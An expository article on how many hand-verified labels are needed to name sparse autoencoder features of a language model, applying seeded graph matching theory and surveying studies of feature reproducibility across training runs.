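# How Many Trusted Labels Are Needed to Identify a Model's Features

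## What it means to name a model's features from a few anchors

A large language model is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists, layer by layer, to predict the next word. The list at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) is called an activation. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how such models work, look for features in these activations. A feature is a direction or single unit that they treat as representing one thing, such as a bridge, a verb tense or a type of programming error. Their tools can return a numbered list of millions of unnamed features. People can verify only a small share of them by hand, so anyone who wants to use the list has to decide how many to verify and how to identify the rest from those.

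Seeded graph matching, a branch of mathematics, deals with a similar task. Its theorems give conditions under which two related networks and a few known matches between their nodes are enough to work out all the other matches. The theorems concern random graphs, so applying them to a real model's features is an inference, and much depends on how well the features fit the assumptions.

### Why features arrive without names

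A single number in an activation rarely stands for one thing. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving the concepts directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so an activation is a mixture of these directions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts the missing word "burglary" in a sentence by mixing a direction for "muddy footprint" with one for "broken window".

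A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. For an activation x, its encoder computes one nonnegative number fᵢ(x) for each feature i in a large dictionary. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total amount of feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any one token.

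In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Feature 31,164,353 of the largest SAE responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Other features responded to security holes in code, deception, flattery of the user or the pursuit of power. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into such features, because a model can have a feature for deception without deceiving anyone.

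Researchers name a model's features after finding them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes doing this either by finding the inputs that activate a feature most strongly or by intervening along its direction in the model. Either way, the name is provisional. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature's description as a hypothesis. They rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as better supported if it also predicts when the feature does not activate, especially on near misses. Verified labels are scarce because this checking takes time.

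This outside step would still be necessary with better training. Suppose the activations of many tokens are the rows of a matrix X = HV, where each row of V is the direction of one true feature and H records how much of each feature every token contains. Swapping two rows of V and the corresponding columns of H leaves X unchanged, as does doubling a row of V and halving its column in H. The activations therefore carry no information about the order of the features or the length of their vectors. Chen and colleagues add another ambiguity, which is that one feature may be split into several fragments, each covering part of the concept.

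Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow for reordering in their definition of success. Two SAEs agree if the features of one can be reordered, with signs flipped where necessary, so that its directions and activations are close to the other's. They prove that SAEs agree when reconstruction error is low and the features that occur together are sufficiently distinct and varied. They also find that the widely used TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations on each token, does not meet this definition. Even an SAE that met it perfectly would list its features in an arbitrary order, so someone would still have to look at what activates a feature to learn what it means, which is how feature 31,164,353 was matched to the Golden Gate Bridge.

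### From a named dictionary to an unnamed one

Suppose one dictionary, perhaps from an earlier training run, has trusted labels and a new dictionary has none. Each dictionary can be represented as a feature graph, where the nodes are features and an edge joins two features that stand in some chosen relation, such as often firing on the same tokens. The labeled graph is the reference, the unlabeled graph is the target, and in the simplest case both have n nodes. A hidden correspondence pairs every reference feature with the target feature that represents the same thing.

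An anchor, called a seed in graph matching, is a pair in this correspondence that someone has verified. For example, if someone establishes that target feature 812 responds to buffer overflows, and the reference also has a buffer-overflow feature, then those two features form an anchor. With m anchors, we have to infer the other n − m names from the edges.

A proposed naming sends each reference feature to a different target feature. It produces an edge disagreement wherever two features have an edge in one graph and their counterparts have none in the other. Lyzinski, Fishkind and Priebe (2013), in *Seeded Graph Matching for Correlated Erdős-Rényi Graphs*, define graph matching as the search for a naming with the fewest disagreements, and seeded graph matching as the same search among the namings that respect the anchors. In symbols, let A and B be the tables of edges of the two graphs,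 with a 1 for each pair of nodes that has an edge and a 0 for each pair that has none. The task is to

minimise ‖A − ΠBΠᵀ‖² over all permutation matrices Π,

where Π reorders the nodes of B and the squared norm adds up the squares of all entries. As NeuroData's *Graph Matching*, a textbook chapter, points out, this sum counts every disagreement twice, because the table of an undirected graph lists each edge in both directions.

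The search is a case of the quadratic assignment problem, which involves assigning items to places when how good each placement is depends on where the other items go. The problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Trying every naming is infeasible because 100 features have 100! possible namings, more than 10¹⁵⁷, and ten anchors still leave 90!, or about 10¹³⁸. Anchors help by providing evidence about the other features. If an unnamed reference feature has edges to three anchors, one can look in the target for a feature with edges to the same three.

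### The correlated random graph model

The theory grew out of research on privacy. Social network operators removed users' names before sharing their connections with advertisers and researchers, assuming this protected them. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, started from a few identified users and worked outwards along their connections. They re-identified, in an anonymous Twitter graph, about a third of the people who verifiably had accounts on both Twitter and the photo-sharing site Flickr, although less than 15% of these people's relationships overlapped between the two sites. The error rate was 12%. The Twitter graph had 224,000 nodes and the Flickr graph 3.3 million, according to *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016).

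This was a demonstration on one pair of networks. In 2011 Pedarsani and Grossglauser, in *On the Privacy of Anonymized Networks*, asked under what conditions re-identification is possible at all, and introduced a random model of two related graphs. Theorists now call it the correlated Erdős–Rényi model, and *Exact recovery for seeded graph matching* (2026) describes it as widely studied. With anchors added, it works as follows:

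1. Take n nodes and join each pair with probability p, independently of all other pairs. This is the parent graph.
2. Go through the edges of the parent and keep each one with probability s. Do the same again, independently, to get a second copy.
3. Renumber the nodes of one copy at random, and hide both the parent and the renumbering.
4. Reveal the true correspondence for m of the nodes.

For features, the parent would be the real pattern of relations among a model's concepts, and the copies would be what two dictionaries capture of it. With n = 10,000, p = 0.01 and s = 0.8, a feature has about 100 neighbours in the parent and 80 in each copy. It has about 64 (nps²) in the shared graph, which consists of the edges present in both copies under the true correspondence. The true naming leaves about 160,000 disagreements, because each copy has lost edges that the other kept, while a naming with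 every feature wrong leaves about 794,000. The true naming is therefore easy to tell from a random guess, but harder to tell from a naming that is nearly right. In a small worked example by Pedarsani and Grossglauser, the true mapping leaves 8 disagreements, and swapping two nodes raises the count only to 10.

Lyzinski and colleagues describe the same kind of graph pair using the correlation between corresponding edges instead of s. That correlation equals s(1 − p)/(1 − ps), which is 0.798 in the example. For sparse graphs, it is nearly the same as s.

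Success has two standard meanings. Mossel and Xu (2018), in *Seeded Graph Matching via Large Neighborhood Statistics*, aim at exact recovery, which requires the probability that the whole correspondence is correct to approach 1 as n grows. Partial recovery requires only that a stated share of the features be matched correctly, such as all but a vanishing fraction. The two differ widely in practice. A single feature without edges in the shared graph can prevent exact recovery while hardly affecting partial recovery. Even when 99% of features are named correctly, the one somebody needs may be named wrongly.

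### Six features and one anchor

An invented example shows what an anchor can do that edges cannot. The reference has six features that respond to aspects of software, and an edge between two features means they often fire together. "Source code" has edges to "licence notices", "unit tests" and "security flaws". "Unit tests" also has an edge to "test reports", and "security flaws" has one to "buffer overflows". The target has features 1 to 6, with edges 4–1, 4–2, 4–6, 2–5 and 6–3.

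Feature 4 must be "source code", since it alone has three neighbours, and feature 1 must be "licence notices", the only neighbour of 4 that leads nowhere else. From there two equal arms branch off. Of the 720 possible namings, two produce no disagreement at all:

| Target feature | First naming | Second naming |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | source code | source code |
| 1 | licence notices | licence notices |
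| 2 | unit tests | security flaws |
| 5 | test reports | buffer overflows |
| 6 | security flaws | unit tests |
| 3 | buffer overflows | test reports |

No algorithm can choose between the two namings from the edges alone, however much computing power it has. If a person reads the texts on which feature 3 fires and finds buffer overflows, that one anchor excludes the second naming and fixes all four uncertain names. An anchor on feature 4 or feature 1 would have taken the same effort and ruled out neither naming, because both give those features the same names.

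Missing edges can make a false naming fit better than the true one. Let the first naming be the true one, and suppose that in the parent graph "licence notices" also has edges to both "test reports" and "buffer overflows". The reference keeps only the edge to "test reports", and the target keeps only the edge to "buffer overflows". The true naming then has two disagreements and the false one has none, so a perfect search for the minimum returns the false naming. The anchor on feature 3 still excludes the false naming, but it doesn't identify the true one, because a naming that exchanges "unit tests" and "licence notices" also has two disagreements. With noisy graphs, one anchor per symmetry may be too few.

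Privacy researchers have tried to exploit such symmetries. Narayanan and Shmatikov discuss a defence that alters a network until every user has several structural doubles, which they consider an extremely strong requirement. Large random graphs seldom have symmetries. For the case where the two copies are identical, Mossel and Xu cite a classical result that a random graph almost surely has none if its average degree is somewhat above log n and the graph is not close to complete. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for the features of a language model, where parallel families of concepts, such as countries and their capitals, could easily produce similar arms.

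### Where real features may depart from the model

In the random model, every edge is independent of the others, so edges between features a and b and between b and c don't change the chance of an edge between a and c. Real features that fire together tend to share a topic, so the first two edges probably make the third much more likely, and two features from the same topic may have almost the same neighbours. *Seeded Graph Matching* (Fishkind, Adali and colleagues, 2012) tests its algorithm on a more flexible model, in which nodes belong to groups and the chance of an edge depends on the two nodes' groups, but given the groups, the edges are still independent. Graph matching is also in tension with the theory of feature recovery, because the graph's edges come from features firing together, while Chen and colleagues' proof that their training method recovers the true features assumes that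 any two of them rarely occur together, in a share of cases well below 1/√n. In their simulations, recovery drops sharply near that level.

Degrees in the random model are also nearly equal. In the example with 10,000 features, almost all would have between 40 and 88 neighbours in the shared graph. But SAE features fire at very different rates. In the 34-million-feature dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, roughly 65% were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. These 22 million features would have no edges in a graph of joint firing on that sample, so no number of anchors elsewhere would help to name them.

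The weakest assumption is that every feature has exactly one counterpart. A feature in one dictionary may split into several in another. In absorption, a general feature doesn't fire where a more specific one does, because the specific feature also represents the general one there. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) calculates how splitting affects similarity. If a feature divides into parts that fire on separate inputs, the similarity between the whole and each part, measured by their joint activation, is the square root of that part's share of the activation energy (the mean squared activation). With four equal parts, each has a similarity of 0.5 to the whole, and a one-to-one matching has to pick one of them and leave the rest matched to other features or to none. The paper instead lets a feature's weight spread over several counterparts.

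Measurements on trained SAEs suggest that matching features one to one loses a lot. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares two ways of carrying a graph of features from one training run to another, and scores each by the share of the other run's graph it reproduces, measured in squared edge weights. Pairing single features scored 0.22, while writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other run scored 0.57. Fishkind and colleagues extend seeded matching to graphs of different sizes, which allows for features that exist in only one dictionary, but each feature of the smaller graph still gets a single partner. When a concept has split into several features, a correct anchor may therefore cover only part of what its label describes.

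## Choosing the features to label and the relations to compare

When a concept has split into several features, researchers have to decide whether to attach its label to a single SAE feature, a group of features, or a subspace, meaning all the directions they can make by combining a given few. They also have to choose which relations to use as edges, because graph matching only works with relations that exist in both dictionaries. Both choices depend on what reappears when they train an SAE again.

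### How often the same feature comes back

The usual test is to train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting weights and compare their feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one component of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. The runs shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose found the same problem across three models, two datasets and several types of SAE. They concluded that an SAE's features should be treated as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model itself uses.

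Very small dictionaries agree much better across training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with 15 features, trained five times. On average, 93.3% of its features had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But 15 features are far too few to include a feature as narrow as buffer overflows.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. They took one run as the reference and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 runs contained a match, meaning a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of runs, but few features were near that average. Just over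 half were "stable", with matches in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were "unstable", with matches in at most 5%.

The type of SAE matters a great deal, even on the same layer and with the same number of features:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
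| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

A ReLU SAE keeps every positive activation and uses a penalty to limit their number, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. ReLU is by far the most reproducible, but it reconstructs the activations less accurately. JumpReLU looks like a reasonable compromise for someone who plans to reuse labels, since it explains almost as much variance as a TopK SAE with 64 active features and has about a third as many unstable features.

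The figures don't transfer well between settings. At the same dictionary size, Gerasimov and colleagues found 0.5% unstable features in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, and 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2. Quadrupling the dictionary raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, but lowered it from 22% to 9% in GPT-2's layer 4. With longer training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The figures also depend on the cut-off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports an overlap of only 20% between runs of its own SAEs on Pythia-70M, using a cosine cut-off of 0.9 instead of 0.7.

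Another option is to change how the dictionary learns. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) drop the SAE's encoder and solve a small optimisation problem for each input, looking for the sparse combination of features that best rebuilds it. They then re-estimate the sizes of the chosen activations without the sparsity penalty, and add a different penalty for features that fire together and point in nearly the same direction. Across 36 configurations, covering two vision models and two language models, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.84 and the average correlation between matched activations was 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best design on each measure. The gain in activations is more useful for labelling, because people label a feature by looking at the inputs on which it fires. The method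 takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues haven't shown that it works on models with billions of parameters.

### A feature, a group or a subspace

Unstable features are unattractive candidates for labelling. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the machine-written descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. Switching off unstable features did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's next-word predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. But this damage was averaged over ordinary text. A feature for a rare kind of dangerous behaviour could be unstable and hardly affect the average, yet still be the one somebody needs to identify.

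These features span much the same subspace in every run. The main directions computed from one run's unstable features also describe those of the other runs well. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recognisable. Many different sets of directions in a plane can produce nearly the same sums, so each run learns a different set. This is enough to produce unstable features, but it may not explain all of them in real models. Something similar happens without SAEs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes how Li and colleagues matched the individual units of two networks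 and found that some had one partner, while others corresponded only as part of a subspace.

For such features, the subspace is the natural unit, but its label is vaguer. One can tell that activity in a region relates to word fragments, but not which fragment.

Labeling features as a group makes sense when the label describes a function. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores for the next token changed. Few features had the same effect everywhere. The effects varied especially widely for features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, presumably because the word to copy is different each time. Yet removing nine of these features together cut the model's accuracy on one artificial classification task from 100% to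 18.4%, while removing similar sets of nine random features left it at 93.6% on average. A label can therefore correctly describe what a feature detects and still be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Anyone planning to intervene on the model needs to verify the group's label.

A clear description doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur, either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Stable features almost disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the remaining ones could still score highly. A feature's recurrence is therefore worth checking before an expert spends an hour verifying it. The direct way to check is to train a handful of extra SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that takes less compute, a classifier that predicts stability from six simple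 statistics and transfers to larger models and to another model family. Gerasimov and colleagues also used extra runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the distinct features of several runs and kept those that recurred most, and after brief tuning the dictionary explained nearly as much variance.

### Comparing directions without a graph

Two SAEs trained on the same layer describe the same activation space, so one can compare their directions without using edges. The same idea works approximately between layers of a model. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced SAE Match, which uses no text. It pairs features one-to-one to minimize the total squared difference between their weights. The squared difference for each possible pair doesn't depend on the other pairs, so this is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve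 exactly, unlike the quadratic problem of matching graphs.

Differences in scale complicate comparisons between layers. In Gemma 2, activation vectors and the thresholds of the JumpReLU SAEs grow from layer to layer, while the decoder directions keep similar lengths. SAE Match therefore multiplies each decoder direction by the feature's threshold and divides its encoder weights by the same number. This makes the weights reflect the layer's scale without changing the SAE's output. One can match features in distant layers by chaining the pairings of the layers in between, although Balagansky and colleagues expected the matches to get worse with distance.

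To evaluate the pairs, they had another language model compare the published descriptions of the two features in each pair. The method failed in the early layers, where almost no pairs had the same meaning, and improved after about layer 10. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features with a counterpart in the next layer were mostly stable, so a label that still applies after retraining is also a better candidate for tracking from layer to layer.

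### Which relation should form the edges

Different models have different coordinates, so directions in one can't be compared directly with directions in the other. A practitioner needs either to fit a map between the two spaces or to find relations within each dictionary that can be compared across the two. There are three obvious relations to consider.

With decoder similarity, two features in a dictionary have an edge if the cosine between their directions exceeds some cut-off. This requires no text, so even features that never fire on the available sample can have edges. The cosines are comparable between models because rotating the whole activation space doesn't change them. However, they also depend on the training method, so both dictionaries should be trained the same way. For example, Choi and colleagues use a penalty that pushes apart the directions of features that fire together,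 so a dictionary trained with it would have different edges from an ordinary SAE's, even on the same model.

Edges based on firing together are closer to the way people think about topics, but they depend on the texts used, so both dictionaries should be run on the same texts. Raw counts favour common features. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens will fire together about 100 times in a million tokens, so an edge should require a count clearly above chance. If each fires on only 0.18% of tokens, the count expected by chance is about three per million, so edges between rare features need a lot of text to be meaningful.

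Attribution measures how much a small change in one feature's activation would change another feature in a later layer. Of the three relations, it is the closest to what the model computes and the furthest from the random graph model. Its edges have a direction and a strength, join two layers, and change from one token to the next. Averaging over many tokens would give a single number per pair, but the variable effects that Hoang and colleagues measured suggest that the average can hide a lot of variation. With TopK SAEs, changing one feature can also change which others are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports that, on five public pairs of SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A graph restricted to the features that were active beforehand misses any that become active after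 the change.

### Whether the relations recur

Evidence on this is thin. A feature can come back while its neighbours don't, and most studies have looked only at the features.

The closest test, in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, used six pairs of SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, each trained from different starting weights. One-to-one pairing of features scored 0.22, and letting features share the same nearest counterpart raised this only to 0.25. Combinations of up to four counterparts per feature reproduced 0.40 of the other run's graph, and combinations of up to 16 reproduced 0.52. Reaching the full 0.57 took up to 32. In layer 3, a single counterpart was a close fit for only 20% of the feature directions, and for 29% even 32 counterparts weren't enough. Much of the graph's structure therefore recurs across runs, but between mixtures of features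 rather than individual ones.

In the same experiment, discarding inactive features lowered the reproduction score. Combinations scored 0.85 on the part of the graph that involves the first run's active features, but 0.47 when the second run's graph kept only its own active features. Restoring the tenth of the inactive features that had come closest to being active recovered 73% of the loss, so attribution graphs should include these nearly active features.

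Indirect evidence suggests that features that fire together in one run also tend to fire together in another. When an active feature had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.9 in the other run, the counterpart was active on the same token 84% of the time, compared with 8% when the tokens were shuffled. If misses were independent, then when two such features fired together, their counterparts would both fire about 71% of the time (0.84²). This is encouraging, but it only covers features that already match closely.

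*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is the usual starting point for decoder similarity across different models. It pairs up features and compares the overall arrangement of the two sets, for example by checking whether features that are similar to each other in one set are also similar in the other. The arrangements do recur, especially in the middle layers. But the score for a whole arrangement can be high even if many individual edges are wrong, so it can't be used as an estimate of s, the chance that an edge survives. Choi and colleagues grouped the features of CLIP, a vision model, into clusters of similar directions. They found that cluster sizes had a correlation of 0.95 between runs of their method and 0.22 for one type of SAE, but this too is a measure of coarse structure. None of these studies reports s, so a practitioner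 has to measure it.

### Estimating n, p and s from two training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same layer are convenient for this because comparing their directions reveals most of the matches between their features that graph matching would normally have to find.

1. Pair the features of runs A and B one to one by cosine similarity and drop the pairs below a cut-off such as 0.7. The number of remaining pairs is n.
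2. Apply the same edge rule to both dictionaries. Among the paired features, count the edges in A, the edges in B and the edges present in both. Call these numbers a, b and c.
3. There are N = n(n − 1)/2 possible edges. The random graph model predicts that a and b are both about Nps, and that c is about Nps². Solving for the unknowns gives

s ≈ 2c/(a + b) and p ≈ ab/(Nc).

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

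In an invented example, two dictionaries have 16,384 features each, and 12,000 features in one pair with 12,000 in the other, so there are about 72 million possible edges among the paired features. Run A has 430,000 of these edges, run B has 434,000, and 259,000 are in both. Then s is about 0.60 and p about 0.01. A feature has on average 2 × 259,000/12,000, or about 43, neighbours in the shared graph, which agrees with nps².

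The formulas produce estimates even when those estimates are meaningless. If two unrelated graphs each contain 30% of all possible edges, they will share 9% by chance, and the formulas will give s = 0.3 and p = 1. An estimate of p close to 1 is therefore a warning that the graphs may be unrelated. The correlation between corresponding edges, s(1 − p)/(1 − ps), is a safer measure. It is 0 for the unrelated graphs and 0.60 for the invented dictionaries.

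Pairing errors make s look lower than it is. If 10% of the pairs are wrong, only about 81% of the edges have both ends correctly paired, and a true s of 0.60 will look like roughly 0.49. Selection makes s look higher, because the features that pair up are the ones that are easy to reproduce, and the edges of the others probably survive less often. The average also hides features with few or no shared edges, so it helps to list the number of shared edges for each feature, especially those that matter for safety. All of this applies to two runs on one model, and a different model would probably lower both n and s.

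### Splits, merges and missing features

In the invented example, 4,384 features in each dictionary have no counterpart in the other. A method that must match every feature will name these too, so at least 27% of its output will be wrong however good the edges are. The obvious remedy is to allow "no counterpart" as an answer.

Splitting causes a different problem, because a one-to-one match can give the whole feature's label to only one of its parts. Choi and colleagues describe a ReLU feature for baseball in Pythia-160M that matches several features in their own dictionary, including ones for team names, pitching and field positions. A one-to-one match might transfer the label "baseball" to the pitching feature. The label would look correct to anyone who checked only the texts on which that feature fires, but a monitor built on it would miss text about other parts of the sport. Splitting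 also weakens the evidence for a match. If the old feature had 40 shared neighbours and they were divided evenly among five parts, each part would share only eight with it.

Merging causes the reverse problem. The labels for pitching and field positions now both belong to a single baseball feature, but one-to-one matching can assign only one of them to it. The other label goes to an unrelated feature, and that match looks like any other. Letting both labels go to the same feature avoids this error, but Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same set of matched features with and without the one-to-one rule. The gains in the attribution experiment came from allowing several counterparts per feature, so a practical record would list, for each label, all the target features that carry part of it, with weights.

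Sometimes one graph is simply part of the other, as when someone has labelled a small family of features and wants to find it in a full dictionary. Shiu, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits on Exact Subgraph Alignment Problem*, studied an idealised version. Take a random graph with n nodes and edge density p, choose r of the nodes at random, copy all the edges between them without error, and remove the names. (They write m for the number called r here.) Finding out which r nodes were chosen is possible if

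(r/2)h(p) − log n → ∞, where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This follows from counting the expected false copies of the pattern. There are at most nʳ ways to place the pattern in the large graph, and a typical wrong placement reproduces all its edges and gaps with probability about e^(−r(r − 1)h(p)/2). Once r is large enough for this small probability to outweigh the number of placements, the expected number of false copies goes to zero. Identifying each node also requires rp − log r → ∞, because otherwise the pattern is likely to have symmetries.

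For n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the two conditions begin to hold at about r = 330 and r = 650, though these are only rough guides because the theorems concern graphs that grow without limit. The general proof that no method can work applies only below about r = 150, and Shiu and colleagues conjecture that the higher threshold for finding the nodes is the true one. In either case, a family of 50 safety-relevant features has far too few internal edges to be found from those edges alone, even with perfect copying and unlimited computing time for a brute-force search.

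Real dictionaries are harder, because each has features the other lacks and the edges between common features differ. Shiu and colleagues leave noisy edges and partial recovery for later work, and their model has no anchors. A family of 50 features may have many edges to features outside it. If some of those outside features are anchors, the edges to them provide evidence not available from the edges within the family.

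## Working out the fewest correct anchors

The number of anchors needed depends on two limits. If two feature graphs share too few edges, they contain no evidence for some of the matches, and anchors on other features can't supply it. Even if they share enough edges, finding the correct matches may take too long. The theorems on both limits assume that every anchor is correct, that the anchors are a random sample, and that every feature has exactly one counterpart. Logarithms below are natural.

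### Features with no shared edges

A feature and its true counterpart share any given other feature as a neighbour with probability ps², so they have no common neighbour with probability (1 − ps²)ⁿ⁻¹, or about e^(−nps²). The expected number of such isolated features is therefore about ne^(−nps²), which drops below 1 once nps², the average degree of the shared graph, exceeds log n.

For a dictionary of 16,384 features, log n is 9.7. With s = 0.8 and a very sparse parent graph (p = 0.0005), the shared degree is only 5.2, and about 87 features are isolated.

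No method can tell these 87 features apart reliably. Cullina and Kiyavash (2016), in *Improved Achievability and Converse Bounds for Erdős-Rényi Graph Matching*, show that the best possible estimator picks the naming with the fewest edge disagreements. Disagreements go up or down in twos, and each extra pair multiplies a naming's probability by

p(1 − s)² / (1 − 2ps + ps²),

which makes it about 50,000 times less probable in this example. But exchanging names among the isolated features adds no disagreements. Under the true naming none of their edges coincide, so an exchange has no agreement to lose and may create some by accident. At least 87! namings fit the two graphs as well as the true one or better.

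The first sufficient condition for exact recovery, from Pedarsani and Grossglauser, comes to 12 log n for s = 0.8. Cullina and Kiyavash later proved that recovery succeeds above 2 log n and fails below log n. They conjectured that log n was the true limit and then proved it for sparse graphs, according to *The graph alignment problem* (2024). Better proofs alone therefore lowered the sufficient condition by a factor of twelve, so a large constant in a theorem may reflect the proof more than the problem.

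Naming only some of the features requires a much lower shared degree. Massoulié (2025) explains in *Computational thresholds in high-dimensional statistics* that, in graphs whose average degree stays constant as they grow, a fixed share of the features can be matched correctly only if the shared degree exceeds 1. Above that threshold, the shared graph has a connected piece containing a fixed share of all nodes. In *Matching recovery threshold for correlated random graphs*, Ding and Du (2022) found the exact threshold for denser graphs. If p = n^(−c), it is the shared degree at which the densest part of the shared graph has 1/c edges per node. For n = 16,384 and p = 0.01, this is at most about 4.2. Matching all but a vanishing share of the features requires the shared degree to grow without bound, though it can grow more slowly than log n. With a shared degree of 5.2, more than 99% of the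 features have at least one shared edge.

Features with few edges are the most likely to go unidentified. The probability that a feature with d edges in the parent graph has no shared edge is (1 − s²)ᵈ. *An efficient reconciliation algorithm for social networks* (Korula and Lattanzi, 2013) includes an example with s = 0.5, where roughly 30% of nodes with four edges have no common neighbour in the two networks. A rare safety-relevant feature could have no shared edges even in a graph that is comfortably above the limit on average.

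### How anchors change this limit

An anchor on one of the 87 isolated features identifies that feature but gives no information about the other 86, because none of them has a shared edge to it. Mossel and Xu prove more generally that if each feature independently has probability α of being an anchor, and nps² is at most log n plus a constant, then every algorithm makes a mistake with probability at least a constant times (1 − α)². The factor is squared because a mistake requires two confusable features that are both not anchors, since a single leftover feature has only one possible counterpart.

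The limit does fall when almost every feature is an anchor. With m anchors, the expected number of isolated features still without a name is (n − m)e^(−nps²), so the requirement becomes

nps² > log(n − m).

*Exact recovery for seeded graph matching* states this condition as nps² > (1 − a) log n when n^(1−a) features remain, so the right-hand side is the logarithm of the number remaining. Below the limit, the graphs almost certainly contain two features whose edges would be just as probable if the two were swapped. A method that ignores the arbitrary numbering is then as likely to return the swapped naming as the true one, so it succeeds at most about half the time. The proof allows for two equal groups of features with different densities within and between them, and only the average density affects the limit. *On the Feasible Region of Efficient Algorithms for Attributed Graph Alignment*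 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same limit for graphs without groups.

For 16,384 features, the required shared degree falls slowly:

| Anchors | Features left to name | Required shared degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,384 | 9.7 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 9.0 |
| 14,746 | 1,638 | 7.4 |
| 16,256 | 128 | 4.9 |

Verifying half the dictionary by hand would lower the requirement by only 0.7. If the graphs fall short of the limit, it is better to look for a relation with more shared edges before collecting more anchors.

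### How anchors save computation

Above the limit, the naming with the fewest disagreements is almost certainly the true one, so a computer with unlimited time would need no anchors. Anchors shorten the search, and Mossel and Xu describe a method that works without them. It chooses K features, tries every possible set of counterparts for them, runs an anchored algorithm on each guess, and keeps the result with the fewest disagreements. This takes up to about nᴷ runs for a dictionary of n features. Replacing three anchors in a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 4.4 trillion runs.

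Faster anchor-free algorithms exist, but the early ones worked only on nearly identical graphs. According to Massoulié, the first required 1 − s to shrink towards zero as the graphs grew, and a later one allowed it to be a small constant. The next advance extended this to every s above about 0.58, the square root of Otter's constant (0.338).

Otter's constant comes from counting trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. The number of tree shapes with k edges grows roughly like (1/0.338)ᵏ. An algorithm can compare how often each shape occurs around two features, but the signal from a single shape shrinks like s²ᵏ. The total signal from all shapes with k edges grows with k only if s² is greater than 0.338.

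Below this threshold, no known polynomial-time method matches sparse graphs without anchors. Massoulié cites a proof that low-degree polynomials of the edges can't match even a fixed share of the nodes in this range. These polynomials cover many standard algorithms, so the proof is good evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't rule out every fast algorithm.

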